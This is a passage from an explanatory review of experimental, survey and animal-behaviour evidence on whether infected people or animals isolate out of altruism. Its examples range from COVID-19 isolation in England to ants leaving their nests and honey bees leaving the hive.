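Nunner and colleagues conclude that players put avoiding disease ahead of earning points, because only 56% of healthy players' decisions to avoid infected people earned them more points than the alternative. But a selfish player who looked beyond the current round would often have dropped an infected contact too. Under the game's reward formula, a player loses about 3 points a round by having five ties instead of six, but loses 8.4 points on average from a 15% chance of a four-round infection.

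The players paid much less attention to clustering, although it could earn them more points per round than an infection took away. Close-knit networks became looser, and networks in which players were rewarded for separate contacts became more clustered. Nunner and colleagues suggest that players noticed a red dot marking an infected person more easily than a gradual change in the network. Infected players lost more points from being shunned than from the infection itself. Someone with three ties earned about 75 points a round instead of 100, while the penalty for the infection was 14 points.

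The amounts of money were tiny. At 500 points to the pound, the penalty for a whole infection was 11 pence, and points raised a player's pay only once they were worth more than the guaranteed £5. Players may have reacted so strongly because they were playing in July 2021, during a real pandemic. Even recovered players, who were immune, avoided infected ones, which suggests they weren't simply calculating their own risk.

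### What infected players can do for others

Infected players in the networking game could also protect their contacts by dropping ties, but they lost points by doing so. Nunner and colleagues found that infected players were, on average, slightly more willing than healthy ones to have ties with healthy people, after adjusting for the number of ties each player had.

This is weak evidence of selfishness, because most infected players had already lost many of their ties. A player who goes from three ties to two loses 19 points a round, while a healthy contact could expect to lose 8.4 points to the infection penalty from one more round of contact. So even someone who cared about the contact's points as much as their own might have kept the tie.

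The odds that an infected player wanted a tie were nearly six times as high with a recovered person as with a healthy person who had no infected contacts. For healthy players, the odds were only about three times as high. Infected players may have preferred recovered people out of concern for others, since they could not infect them, or because they expected healthy players to refuse a tie.

Other epidemic games give infected players no such choice. In *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment*, only healthy players make decisions. In *Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan leads to a lasting increase in social distancing*, players in groups of five can pay 35 points to distance themselves, which stops them from catching the disease from others or passing it on. But they decide before the computer picks the first patient, so they may be paying to protect themselves,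 the others or both.

In *Using Smartphones to Study Vaccination Decisions in the Wild* (2024), a simulated disease spread between the phones of 494 students at a Danish university when the students came close to each other. Players who had not vaccinated immediately were more likely to do so later if they saw that many others were still susceptible. Their motive is again uncertain, since they may have wanted to protect those people or feared that the disease would soon reach them.

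An experiment planned for March to December 2027 could help to separate these motives. *Effect of local versus global risk and normative information on voluntary quarantine* (McCool, Mkandawire and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone game in which players will decide each day whether to enter a simulated quarantine, and will lose points if they do. The main aim is to compare the effects of information about close contacts and about the whole group, but the app will also record each player's daily decision and infection state. If infected players know their state, researchers could check how many give up points for a quarantine that no longer protects them.

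### When nobody knows who is infected

In *The transmission game* (2022), Woike, Hafenbrädl and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which players never learn whether they are infected. In May 2020 they ran two studies with 700 Americans in all, in groups of 100. The computer infected eight players in each group, then paired everyone at random for each of 25 rounds.

A careful action earned 8 points and a risky one earned 40. When an infected player was paired with a healthy one, the chance of transmission was 5% if both were careful, 15% if one chose the risky action and 25% if both did. Anyone infected by the end lost all their points. The instructions described the infection only as a change of colour, and fewer than 15% of players in the second study connected the game with the pandemic when asked.

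A player could expect to earn more from the risky action than from the careful one, whatever the others did. But once more than about 10% of choices were risky, further risk-taking lowered the group's average earnings. In the second study, Woike and colleagues tested five ways of encouraging caution against a control group.

| What players received | Risky choices | Players infected by the end |
|---|---|---|
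| Nothing extra | 41.8% | 69.1% |
| Number of careful players in an earlier game | 45.8% | 72.8% |
| Number of infected players in an earlier game | 44.0% | 70.7% |
| A simulator of possible outbreaks | 33.6% | 60.4% |
| A demonstration of how one infection leads to others | 30.0% | 56.5% |
| A message about protecting one's own and others' bonus money | 18.6% | 43.3% |

The message worked best, but it appealed to both self-interest and concern for others, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more. The message also explained why the risky action was harmful and reminded players in every round.

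Players took fewer risks after seeing the demonstration of a chain of infection. This result is more directly relevant to the altruism theory, which assumes that people count the later infections they might cause. But a selfish player could also have become more cautious after the demonstration, since more infections early in the game meant more danger for them later.

Telling players how many others had been careful did not make them more careful, although most choices in the earlier game were careful. This doesn't contradict the theory that infected altruists have more reason to isolate when others do, because players who didn't know whether they were infected may mainly have wanted to avoid infection themselves.

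### Putting a stranger at risk for money

In *Prosociality predicts health behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021) used a task closer to the choice an infected person faces. In their Risk Dictator Game, a player and a stranger each start with $10. The player chooses the probability that the stranger loses the $10, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, and earns money for each step above 0%. Each player made this choice at five rates of pay, from $0.50 to $10 a step. One player in ten received real money for one randomly selected decision.

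Over 70% of players put no risk on the stranger at $0.50 a step, and 34% still put none at $10 a step. About a third accepted no risk to the stranger at any rate of pay, while 7% sacrificed the stranger's money even for small gains.

The players were 967 Swedes who had answered a separate survey about their health behaviour in April 2020. Sweden was then relying mainly on recommendations, so people were freer to choose how to behave than in countries with strict stay-at-home rules. To make the two surveys look unrelated, Campos-Mercade and colleagues left at least a week between them and used different formats and university affiliations.

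The main health score combined four behaviours that mainly protect others: coughing and sneezing into the elbow and, for people with symptoms, isolating, informing recent contacts and covering the face. People with the most prosocial result in the game scored 0.4 standard deviations higher on average than those with the least prosocial result. The difference fell to 0.29 after the researchers controlled for factors including income, attitudes to risk, worries about infection, personality and trust.

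The link is real but modest. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a difference of 0.4 means that someone at the top of the prosociality scale would report better behaviour than someone at the bottom about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. The game predicted donations of real money to a COVID-19 fund about twice as strongly, with a difference of 0.84. Generosity in a money game therefore seems to predict other decisions about money better than it predicts behaviour when ill.

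The pandemic probably did not create the link. Campos-Mercade and colleagues had answers from 2018 about willingness to give to good causes for 197 of the Swedes, and those who had been more willing to give reported more responsible behaviour in 2020. Jordan, Yoeli and Rand (2021), in *Don't get it or don't spread it*, found a similar but weaker pattern among 1,522 Americans. Those who had given more to a stranger in paid games between 2012 and 2018 had stronger intentions to take precautions in 2020, but past giving accounted for less than 1% of the variation in these intentions.

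### "Don't get it" or "don't spread it"

Jordan and colleagues also tested whether appeals to self-interest or to concern for others work better. In mid-March 2020, they showed Americans a text and a flier warning that the coronavirus threatened them personally, their community, or both. Participants rated their intentions to take precautions, such as washing their hands and staying at home if they felt even slightly sick, from 0 to 100.

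In these first two studies, with 2,176 participants in total, the community message led to an average score of 82.5, compared with 79.9 for the personal message. The community message's advantage had disappeared by the second half of April, when Jordan and colleagues tested updated messages on 3,985 people. All three messages raised intentions by 3 to 4 points, with no significant difference between them, and it is unclear from the data why the result changed.

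In December 2020, the researchers tried similar appeals to download a contact-tracing app in a newsletter with 152,556 subscribers. Among people who opened the email, 6.3% clicked the link after a message about themselves, 6.6% after one about others and 7.3% after one about both. But the publisher had divided subscribers by surname and sent the messages on different days with different news, so the small advantage of the combined message may have had another cause.

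Jordan and colleagues point out that they mostly measured intentions, which people may exaggerate to look responsible. Most of their participants could still catch the disease, so they also had personal reasons to take precautions. The similar results for the two appeals in April may therefore not hold for people who know they are infected.

### From gifts to the altruism weight

Neumann-Böhme, Sabat and Attema (2022), in *Altruism and the Link to Pro-social Pandemic Behavior*, asked 7,025 people in seven European countries how much of an unexpected €1,000 they would donate. About 69% said they would give something, and the average gift was 11.7% of the money. These shares can't be compared directly with the critical altruism χc, which can be as low as 0.00001, because a person who gives away 20% does not necessarily have an altruism weight of 0.2.

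If every euro is equally valuable to the person who has it, someone who values a stranger's euro at 0.2 of their own would give nothing, because each euro is worth more to them if they keep it. A gift of 20% makes sense only if each extra euro is worth less the more one has, or if the giver follows a rule about sharing.

If the value of money grows with its logarithm, someone dividing a sum with one stranger chooses the share g that makes this expression as large as possible:

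ln(1 − g) + χ · ln(g)

If the value of money grows with the logarithm of the sum, the best choice is g = χ/(1 + χ), so a gift of 20% implies a χ of 0.25. If the value grows with the square root of the sum instead, the same gift implies a χ of 0.5. If extra money loses its value faster than in the logarithmic case, χ can be as low as 0.06.

The Risk Dictator Game produces even odder weights. Each step costs the stranger $2 on average. If players were only adding up money, refusing to earn $0.50 a step would require a weight χ above 0.25 on the stranger's money, and refusing $10 would require a χ above 5. A third of the Swedes would then have to value a stranger's money at more than five times their own. They more likely followed a rule against endangering others for personal gain. Someone with such a rule might isolate when ill without weighing the costs and benefits.

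Even an accurate weight for one stranger may not apply to each stranger in a large group. A person with a χ of 0.2 for each of ten million strangers would spend a week in full isolation to spare each of them 0.3 seconds of isolation. If the 0.2 were instead split among all ten million, χ would be 0.00000002 for each stranger. The person would then barely accept a week alone to save all ten million from an illness five times as bad as that week. Most people are probably somewhere between these extremes, but a game with one recipient can't measure where.

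If a weight of 0.2 for one recipient shrank 2,000-fold when applied to each member of a population, χ would be 0.0001, still ten times the lowest threshold. The reduction could be at most about 500-fold for the COVID-19-like disease without a vaccine, which required a χ of about 0.0004. It could be at most about 33-fold in the earlier example where 64% of infected people isolated completely, because one more person needed a weight of about 0.006 to join them.

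### When more victims do not bring more concern

Lynch and colleagues assume that concern grows in proportion to the number affected, so preventing 450 infections counts 450 times as much as preventing one. Two experiments that Jordan and colleagues review give some reason to doubt this. In an American study by Capraro and Barcelo, a warning about the threat to people's community raised intentions to wear a mask, compared with no message. A warning about the threat to the country had no significant effect, though far more people live there. In a Danish study by Falco and Zaccagni, text messages about the danger to the reader or their family raised intentions to stay at home, but messages about others or the country did not.

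This evidence is indirect, because the larger groups were also more distant from the reader. A Facebook experiment by Banker and Park suggests that distance matters too. Advertisements about protecting "your loved ones" attracted about as many clicks as ones about protecting "yourself", but ones about "your community" attracted fewer.

If concern grew only with the square root of the number of people helped, 450 infections would count as much as 21 do in the model. An infected person would then need about 21 times as much altruism to cut their contacts to a third.

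But some people might isolate even if they cared no more about 450 infections than about one. For a COVID-19-like disease, giving up two thirds of one's contacts is a loss of 0.44 in the model's units, while a single infection does about 4.4 of harm. A weight of 0.1 for one possible victim is therefore enough to make isolating worthwhile, and a 20% gift can imply a weight that large. Someone who thinks only about the person they might infect, and ignores whether that person would catch the disease anyway, could isolate even when most other infected people go out.

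## Surveys and field data: who isolates, and whether altruism predicts it

In the spring of 2022, about half of the people in England who tested positive for COVID-19 said they had fully followed the advice to isolate, although the law no longer required it. In the selfish models, people who know they are infected stay at home only if they feel too ill to go out. Altruism may explain much of the difference between the models and the reported behaviour, but habit, fear and social pressure can also keep people at home.

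### People with symptoms

Smith, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK*, analysed 37 online surveys from March 2020 to January 2021, each with about 2,000 participants. Official guidance told people with a new cough, a fever or, from May 2020, a loss of smell or taste to stay at home. The surveys asked participants who had had any of these symptoms in the past week why, if at all, they had left home since the symptoms began. The researchers counted anyone who gave a reason as not isolating and excluded people who had since tested negative.

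By this measure, only 20% of 3,567 people with symptoms isolated. The measure is too strict, because it counts trips made after the required period was over. From October 2020, participants also reported how soon they first went out, and 42.5% of 1,213 people did not leave home in the first ten days. By contrast, about 70% of participants without symptoms said they would not leave home if they developed symptoms the next morning.

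The most common reasons for going out were to buy groceries or medicine (21.5%) and to go to work (15.8%). Others said their symptoms were mild or had passed, or that they were bored. About 12% went out to help or care for a vulnerable person. For them, concern for someone else was a reason to leave home, as in Toxvaerd's essential contacts.

Many participants may not have thought they were infected. Only about half could identify the main symptoms of COVID-19, and 18% of those with symptoms requested a test. In the group whose first ten days Smith and colleagues analysed in detail, about a quarter thought COVID-19 was causing their symptoms. Some of the others were surely right that they had an ordinary cold. But even among those who thought they had COVID-19, only 47% isolated fully by staying at home throughout, compared with 39% of the rest. The researchers made so many comparisons that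 this difference could be due to chance.

Careless answers may have made the rate look lower than it was. Smith and colleagues note that people who fill in surveys for the reward without paying attention can distort results for small groups. Only about 6% of responses came from people reporting symptoms. If 2% of all participants clicked at random and half of those ticked a symptom, that half would make up about a sixth of the group reporting symptoms. Smith and colleagues' 2022 correction fixed separate errors in identifying repeat participants and classifying their socioeconomic grade, and left the main findings unchanged.

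### People who tested positive

The bulletin series *Coronavirus and self-isolation after testing positive in England* (2022) reports telephone surveys in which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked adults who had tested positive what they had done since. The law required people who tested positive to isolate from September 2020 until 24 February 2022. After that, the government only advised it.

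| Time of interview | Rule | Followed it fully | No contact with anyone outside the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Law | 86% | 84% |
| November 2021 | Law | 75% | – |
| February 2022 | Law | 80% | 77% |
| 28 February to 8 March 2022 | Law, then advice | 64% | 78% |
| 17 to 26 March 2022 | Advice | 53% | 67% |
| 28 March to 2 April 2022 | Advice | 51% | 67% |

These rates are much higher than Smith and colleagues found, partly because the ONS respondents had a test result. People willing to take a test may also have been more willing to isolate. Smith and colleagues' participants answered anonymously online, whereas ONS interviewers called people from official records, some of whom may not have wanted to admit breaking the law. In May 2021, ONS interviewed only about 20% of the people it tried to reach.

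The two sets of results can both be true. Suppose 18% of people with symptoms request a test. If 86% of these people and about 33% of the others isolate, the overall isolation rate is 42.5%.

In the May 2021 survey, 84% of people who had symptoms before their test followed the rules while waiting for the result. Compliance was 98% in the 24 hours after a positive result and 96% for the rest of the period. Selfish people would comply less after a positive result, not more. But the legal duty also began with the positive test, so the change need not come from concern for others.

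The surveys from early 2022 give a better idea of what the law contributed. Around the beginning of March, ONS interviewed people who had tested positive just before the law ended, drawn from the same contact-tracing database as before. Full compliance was 16 percentage points lower than in February, but the share who met nobody from outside their household hardly changed. The additional rule-breaking at this stage seems to have been mostly people going out without meeting anyone.

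By late March, full compliance had fallen to about half, and a third of people had met someone from another household. In the last ONS survey, 44% of those who left home wore a mask every time, down from 75% in January. The end of the law may not explain the whole decline, because ONS had to switch to a different list of positive tests, and the end of contact tracing probably changed who took a test.

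In mid-March, 98% still agreed that following the isolation advice was important, while 53% had followed it fully. The most common reason for going out was outdoor exercise or recreation, so the gap is smaller than it looks. *Intention to adhere to test, trace, and isolate during the COVID‐19 pandemic* notes that interviews suggest many breaches carried little risk, such as exercising outdoors away from other people. In the theory, these people would count as having cut their activity almost to zero.

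Even so, this much isolation would not contain a disease with an R0 of 3, for which about two thirds of infected people must know their status and isolate. The 67% who met nobody outside their household are a share of people who had tested positive, not of everyone infected. If only half of all infected people found out in time, a third would isolate, and each case would still infect two others.

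The result also fits poorly with a very small altruism weight. The virus was widespread in England in March 2022, and the earlier calculations suggest that isolating then permanently prevented few infections. Someone who valued a stranger's welfare at a thousandth of their own would have had little reason to stay at home. The half who isolated anyway may have cared more than this about the people they were likely to meet, or may have followed a rule to stay at home when infected.

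### After the rules ended

The series has no later figure because ONS stopped collecting these data. Official advice is still to isolate, but it is less strict than before. The UK Health Security Agency's *How to avoid catching flu, COVID-19 and other respiratory illnesses this winter* (2025) tells people with symptoms to "try to stay at home" if they have a high temperature or feel too unwell for work or normal activities. It also recommends a mask for those who need to go out.

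People who feel too unwell for normal activities have a selfish reason to follow this advice. People with a mild cough and no fever may be just as infectious, and their behaviour would reveal the most about altruism, but they do not have to stay at home under the advice.

More recent data come from FluSurvey, in which volunteers in the UK regularly report their symptoms online. *Monitoring influenza-like symptoms in the UK through participatory surveillance* covers the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. Influenza-like illness was common among the volunteers and often disrupted their routines or kept them off work, but the large majority did not contact a health service about it. Absence from work is a poor measure of isolation because it includes people who were simply too ill to work and leaves out those who isolated while working from home.

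### When isolating costs less

The altruism a person needs to choose isolation rises in proportion to the cost of isolating, so sick pay should have a large effect among people who care a little about others.

Smith and colleagues found some signs of this. They measured financial hardship on a scale from 3 to 15, and each additional point was associated with 9% lower odds of staying at home since symptoms began. If that holds along the whole scale, people in the greatest hardship had about a third of the odds of people in the least. People working in key sectors, many of whom could not work from home, had about half the odds of other people. Neither link was clear when they counted only the first ten days, a measure for which they had fewer responses.

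People in hardship may also differ in housing, health or the help they can get from others, so these links do not prove that lost wages were the cause. Smith and colleagues also cite an Israeli survey by Bodas and Peleg, in which compensation influenced compliance with self-isolation. The survey is closer to a test of sick pay, and its result supports the prediction.

Among people who tested positive, the evidence that money affects isolation is weaker. In May 2021, 27% told the ONS they had lost income by isolating, but full compliance did not differ significantly between richer and poorer areas. By then everyone had a legal reason to isolate, which may have hidden the effect of money. About a third of those who left home against the rules went to work, school or university.

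People who already work from home may also give up less by isolating. In a study of households around Seattle, *Absenteeism and Health Behavior Trends Associated With Acute Respiratory Illness*, participants stayed at home and avoided other households more often when ill in the first year of the pandemic than they had before it. They did not report more disruption to work or school, possibly because many of them were already working or studying at home.

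Sick pay doesn't help people who live alone and have no one to bring them food, or people who go out because they are bored or depressed. Grocery deliveries might have kept more of Smith and colleagues' participants at home than payments would have.

### Altruism and distancing in Germany

Quaas and colleagues tried to measure how much altruism reduced contacts among people who did not know they were infected. They defined a contact as coming within two metres of someone. On average, the Germans in their March 2020 survey had cut their contacts to about a quarter of the previous year's level.

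Midway through the survey, the government announced a ban on meeting more than one person from outside the household. Contacts were already falling and continued to fall at much the same pace, and people's stated motives did not change. The ban seems to have had little immediate effect, although people may have expected it.

Quaas and colleagues estimated what the same people would have done if they had been selfish. Respondents had attributed 52% of their motive, on average, to protecting themselves and their household, and the researchers assumed that this was also the selfish share of the reason for giving up the last contact. They then used a model of how much people value contacts to calculate how many respondents would have kept if only that share had counted. The table compares the results with the utilitarian optimum at that moment, all as percentages of normal contacts.

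| Group | If purely selfish | As reported | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 60 | 40% | 29% | 3% |
| Women under 60 | 29% | 21% | 2% |
| Men 60 and over | 37% | 27% | 5% |
| Women 60 and over | 31% | 23% | 4% |

Altruism closed about 30% of the gap between selfish behaviour and the optimum. On Quaas and colleagues' scale from selfish to planned behaviour, the four groups had values of only 0.08 to 0.12. A small weight on the planner's estimate of an infection's cost has a large effect because, when infections are rare, that estimate is several times the private cost.

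The 30% figure treats the share of motives that respondents stated as a share of costs, which they were not asked about. It also includes concern for family and close friends, which made up most of the unselfish share. Concern for strangers, which the altruism weight χ measures, must have contributed less.

Lynch and colleagues object that such a mixture of selfish and planned behaviour is not a Nash equilibrium. This objection weakens the forecasts more than the survey results. The planner's estimate of the harm an infection does assumes that everyone else will follow the plan. A real altruist would have to consider what others will actually do, and might then prefer a different number of contacts. The estimate of 30% is therefore best read as a description of German behaviour in one week, and the model's longer forecast for partly altruistic people is less reliable.

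The comparison between entirely selfish people and the planner does not have this problem. In both cases, contacts eventually settle at about a third of normal, but infections are then roughly 100 times more common among selfish people, who give up that many contacts only when their own risk is substantial. The planner keeps infections lower by cutting contacts early.

This supports one part of the altruism theory, that acting early has a large and lasting benefit. It cannot test the main prediction, because known patients have no choice in the model. The survey cannot test it either, because it asked the general public about their contacts when almost all Germans were still susceptible.

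### Do more altruistic regions move around less?

*Social Interactions in Pandemics* (Alfaro, Faia and colleagues; working paper 2020, journal version 2024) compared measures of altruism with movement in cities around the world. They measured movement by daily requests for directions in Apple Maps from January to June 2020. Their measures of altruism, patience and trust were regional averages of answers to the Global Preferences Survey, which questioned 80,000 people before the pandemic. The main comparison covers 262 cities in 23 countries, with 111 of the cities in the United States.

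Alfaro and colleagues asked whether lockdowns changed movement less in altruistic regions. Their estimates control for lasting differences between cities, month-to-month changes within each country, and fear, measured by Google searches for "Coronavirus". They estimate that a lockdown reduced walking by about 33% in a region with average altruism, but by 26% in a region one standard deviation more altruistic. For public transport, the reductions were 41% and 29%. When the lockdown ended, walking rose by about 21% in the average region and 7% in the more altruistic one.

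They conclude that lockdowns reduced movement less in altruistic regions because people there had already reduced it voluntarily. Their graphs support this, since use of public transport fell further before lockdowns in the most altruistic quarter of regions than in the least altruistic quarter. Without the graphs, the estimates would be ambiguous. A smaller fall after a lockdown could also mean that people were less willing to obey it, and movement that has fallen less has less room to recover.

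Other traits could explain this result, because altruistic regions also tended to be more patient and more trusting. Alfaro and colleagues tested those two traits separately and found similar effects for both. A patient person, for example, may stay at home to protect their own future health. The result for altruism was also weaker when the researchers replaced lockdown dates with an index of how strict the rules were, and it remained statistically clear only for public transport.

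The map searches measure general caution rather than self-isolation, because they don't identify who is infected and most people in these cities were healthy or believed they were. The link with altruism is still useful evidence, since a model in which people are selfish doesn't explain why more generous regions would react earlier to the same level of fear.

### The network model built on these data

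Alfaro and colleagues then built a model in which infected people do isolate out of altruism. An infected person's payoff includes δ times the wellbeing of a susceptible person, and δ is 0.5 in the simulations. The person gives up social activity until the enjoyment lost by giving up a little more equals:

δ × β × (the added chance of infecting a susceptible person) × (the loss from becoming infected)

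Here β is 0.95, so losses in the next period count slightly less than losses now. In the simulations, infected altruists reduce their social activity, so healthy people need to reduce theirs by less. A planner also chooses a milder lockdown for altruists than for selfish people.

In the network version, the population is divided into young, middle-aged and older people, who meet their own age group more often than the others. Older people recover more slowly and distance themselves the most. The planner's rules are strictest for the age group where the outbreak begins, and stricter overall when the groups mix more, because the disease then spreads more easily between them.

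Alfaro and colleagues' model differs from Lynch and colleagues' in an important way. In its formula, the added chance of infecting a susceptible person is proportional to the number of people already infected, because the formula treats one patient's activity as if it changed the behaviour of all patients. An altruist therefore has almost no reason to isolate when cases are rare, even though isolation could end the outbreak at that stage. The reason to isolate grows with the epidemic, and the model can explain a flatter peak.

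### Different reasons, same behaviour

A woman who tests positive and stays at home for a week may want to protect her colleagues, or she may have a fever. She may also fear a fine, or disapproval from an employer who knows about the test. In the ONS surveys of March 2022, 94% of respondents who were in work or on leave said their employer knew they were supposed to isolate, so social pressure could continue after the legal requirement to isolate had ended.

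Fear for oneself is a weaker motive for people who already have the disease, but they may still fear infecting the people they live with. According to *Understanding adherence to self-isolation in the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic*, earlier studies linked isolating to receiving help from others and to seeing isolation as a way to protect one's household and the wider community. But household members are most exposed at home, so protecting them is not a good reason to isolate there. The link with protection may instead reflect a general belief that following the guidance is right.

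Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by choosing whom to study. In the summer of 2021, the ONS surveyed people who had been in contact with a case and were legally required to isolate. Full compliance was reported by 86% of those who never developed symptoms and 94% of those who did. Feeling ill cannot explain why people without symptoms complied, but the legal requirement can. The 8-point difference between the groups could come from illness, greater concern about infecting others, or both.

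It would be more informative to study people who test positive but have no symptoms, no legal duty to isolate, and an employer who does not know the result. If altruism keeps them at home, they should isolate more strictly when more of the people they would meet are susceptible rather than immune. Isolation driven by fear of disapproval would not follow that pattern. Offering paid leave to some of them at random would show how much lost income affects their decision.

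### Outbreaks that nobody records

None of the outbreaks in these studies looks like Indefinite Suppression. Germany from April to August 2020 comes closest. Each case infected about one other person on average, and in August more than 99% of the population was still susceptible. But healthy people had given up most of their contacts in March, whereas in Indefinite Suppression they live almost normally. Quarantine and official restrictions also helped hold infections down. In England in 2022, many infected people isolated voluntarily, but the epidemic was far too large for isolation to contain it.

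This is not strong evidence that Indefinite Suppression never happens, because a successful case would be easy to miss. In the earlier example with χ = 0.01, fewer than 900 people in a city of ten million caught the disease. A survey of 2,000 residents would probably include none of them. Researchers start surveys and collect mobility data once an epidemic is large, so they mostly study diseases that people have failed to contain.

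Successful isolation could also make a disease appear less infectious than it is. In the same example, R0 is 3, but each case infects fewer than one other person. Epidemiologists who did not know that patients were isolating would conclude that the disease spreads poorly, and would not realize that altruism had prevented an epidemic.

But many small outbreaks die out by chance, so their size alone is not evidence of altruism. Most people infected with a disease like COVID-19 may infect nobody, even if they live normally. To find real cases of suppression, researchers would have to follow many separate introductions of a disease known to spread well elsewhere. For each one, including those that ended after a handful of cases, they would have to record how soon patients realised they were ill and whom they met afterwards.

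## Observation of animals: do sick animals isolate?

Dying ants leave their nests, and honey bees in poor health often leave the hive. Outside the social insects, there is little evidence that sick animals isolate to protect others, and a direct test in mice found no sign of it. The altruism theory applies to animals because natural selection can favour behaviour that harms an individual but helps its relatives, even if the animals do not understand infection.

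### Hamilton's rule

Biologists call this process kin selection. Relatives share genes, so an animal that protects its relatives can help to spread the gene that makes it do so. W. D. Hamilton published the condition for this in 1964. A gene for helping spreads if:

r · b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and b is the total number gained by the animals it helps. Their relatedness to the helper, r, is 1/2 for full siblings in most animals, 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 1/32 for second cousins.

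Suppose a sick animal that isolates loses 0.3 offspring on average, because it misses chances to mate. By isolating, it protects three group members from an infection that would have made each of them lose 0.6 offspring. The benefit is 1.8, so selection favours isolation if relatedness r exceeds 0.3/1.8, or 1/6. Half-siblings meet this threshold but first cousins do not. If each of the three infections would have led to nine more, the benefit is 18 and the threshold falls to 1/60, so even second cousins are closely enough related.

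This is the one-step rule for isolating, with r in place of the altruism weight χ. Lynch and colleagues expect χ to evolve towards the genetic similarity of the group. Since the critical altruism χc can be tiny, they suggest that isolation could evolve even among distant relatives.

Their lowest value of χc, 0.00001, does not apply to most animals, because it depends on an expected vaccine and a tiny initial outbreak. In a group of 20 animals, a single case is 5% of the group. With R0 = 3 and α = 5, the formula for an epidemic without a vaccine then gives a threshold of about 0.026, just below the relatedness of second cousins. This is only a rough guide, because the formula was derived for very large populations, but a chain of infection in a group of 20 cannot be long.

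### Related compared with whom?

Any two members of a species share most of their genes, but Hamilton's rule depends on whether the animals being helped are more likely than their competitors to carry the helper's genes.

Suppose 30% of a population carries a gene for isolating when sick. If 30% of the animals that an isolating carrier protects also have the gene, saving them does not make the gene more common, and relatedness, r, is zero. If 40% of them have it, r is (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.14. *Why Do We Feel Sick When Infected* (Shakhar and Shakhar, 2015) states the same condition for behaviour that helps all group members alike: average relatedness must be higher within the group than in the whole population. Many species meet this condition because the young settle near where they were born.

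The model of Lynch and colleagues has a single, randomly mixing population. If its members also compete only with one another, their average relatedness is about zero, and kin selection does not favour isolation however low χc is. The prediction for animals therefore requires separate groups, with disease spreading mainly within them and competition mainly between them. If relatives compete for the same food or nest sites, an animal saved from infection may displace another relative, which reduces or cancels the benefit of isolation.

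### Ants that leave the nest to die

*Moribund Ants Leave Their Nests to Die in Social Isolation* (Heinze and Walter, 2010) reports an experiment on workers of the ant *Temnothorax unifasciatus*. Chapuisat describes the experiment in *Social Evolution*, a commentary in the same journal issue. Each colony consisted of one queen and her offspring, so the workers were close relatives. They nested in small artificial cavities inside an arena where they could forage. Heinze and Walter exposed some workers to the spores of a deadly fungus. Most workers that died of the infection had permanently left the nest hours or days before death.

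The fungus might have driven the ants out in order to spread. To test this, Heinze and Walter shortened the lives of uninfected workers by exposing them to air with 95% carbon dioxide. These ants also left before they died, as did workers dying of unknown causes in undisturbed colonies. The dying ants walked out without other workers carrying them. Among the workers exposed to carbon dioxide, those that left died sooner than those the researchers kept inside, so leaving did not help them recover.

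The ants seem to leave because they are dying, whether or not they are infected. A dying worker with no offspring loses very little by leaving, so even a small benefit to the colony satisfies Hamilton's rule. By contrast, people in the altruism model expect to recover, and they give up contacts they value. Chapuisat adds that dying ants might leave to save the colony food, particularly if disease is rare in nature. To show that the behaviour evolved to prevent disease, researchers would have to compare how much colonies are harmed when infected workers die inside the nest and when they die outside it.

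*Queens stay, workers leave* (2018) reports similar behaviour in a related ant. During the first ten days after treatment, a median of 3.4% of young workers were outside the nest in colonies with infected workers, compared with 0.8% in control colonies. For old workers, the medians were 6.0% and 1.7%. But infected ants did not avoid healthy ones inside the nest, and one infected ant carried an egg.

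Some ants change their behaviour well before they are dying. *Infectious diseases and social distancing in nature* (Stockmaier, Stroeymeyt and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which black garden ants exposed to a fungus spent more time outside the nest. Ants that care for the young and ants that forage also kept further apart, including ants that had not been exposed. These changes resemble the isolation and social distancing in the human models more closely than a dying ant's departure does.

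### Honey bees that leave or are dragged out

Shakhar and Shakhar cite a 2010 study by Rueppell, Hayworth and Ross, in which honey bees in poor health ate less, brought less nectar to the hive and went off to die alone. Conroy and Holman (2022), in *Social immunity in the honey bee*, treated workers with lipopolysaccharide (LPS), a component of bacterial cell walls that triggers an immune response without an infection. Many of these bees left the hive and died, but other workers had dragged some of them out, so it can be hard to tell whether a bee leaves by itself.

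*Ecto- and endoparasite induce similar chemical and brain neurogenomic responses* (2013) infers from the absence of attacks by nestmates that bees with parasites leave voluntarily. The absence of attacks rules out one form of expulsion but does not show why the bees leave. *Stress drives premature hive exiting behavior that leads to death* (2024) describes workers two to seven days old that had carried parasitic mites as pupae. They walked out of the hive before they could fly, dropped to the ground and kept walking until they died. One of the researchers' hypotheses was that leaving limits the spread of parasites, but the paper's title attributes the behaviour to stress.

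### Ant pupae that signal a fatal infection

An infected ant pupa cannot leave the nest, but workers can destroy it before it becomes infectious. In the invasive garden ant *Lasius neglectus*, workers take fatally infected pupae out of their cocoons, bite them and disinfect them. Stockmaier and colleagues report that removing infected brood reduced transmission by 95% in this species.

Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, investigated whether infected pupae signal workers to destroy them or workers simply notice a smell that every infected pupa gives off. A signal meant for workers should appear only when workers are present, so the researchers infected some pupae with a fungus, gave others a sham treatment, and kept each pupa either alone or with two workers. They analysed 323 worker pupae and 103 queen pupae.

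Ants pass chemicals to one another by touch, so the researchers had to separate what each pupa produced from what the workers left on it. They fed the workers sugar containing a heavier form of carbon, which marked the workers' chemicals, and subtracted these from the total. Infected worker pupae produced more of two surface chemicals, but only when workers were present. The pupae's immune genes responded to infection whether or not workers were present, so the increase was not just a by-product of the immune response.

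Workers unpacked healthy pupae more often when Dawson and colleagues had coated them with an extract from signalling pupae than with one from non-signalling pupae. The result was only just statistically significant for worker pupae (p = 0.0496 in a one-sided test) and clearer for queen pupae (p = 0.0145).

Infected queen pupae did not signal, although they had received about ten times as much fungus as worker pupae. They also fought the infection better. The amount of fungus in them fell almost threefold after its peak, while in worker pupae it kept rising. Dawson and colleagues conclude that pupae signal when their own immune system is failing, not whenever they are infected. This fits Hamilton's rule, since a pupa that is going to die anyway has little to lose. The experiment did not include queen pupae with a fatal infection, so it is unknown whether they would signal.

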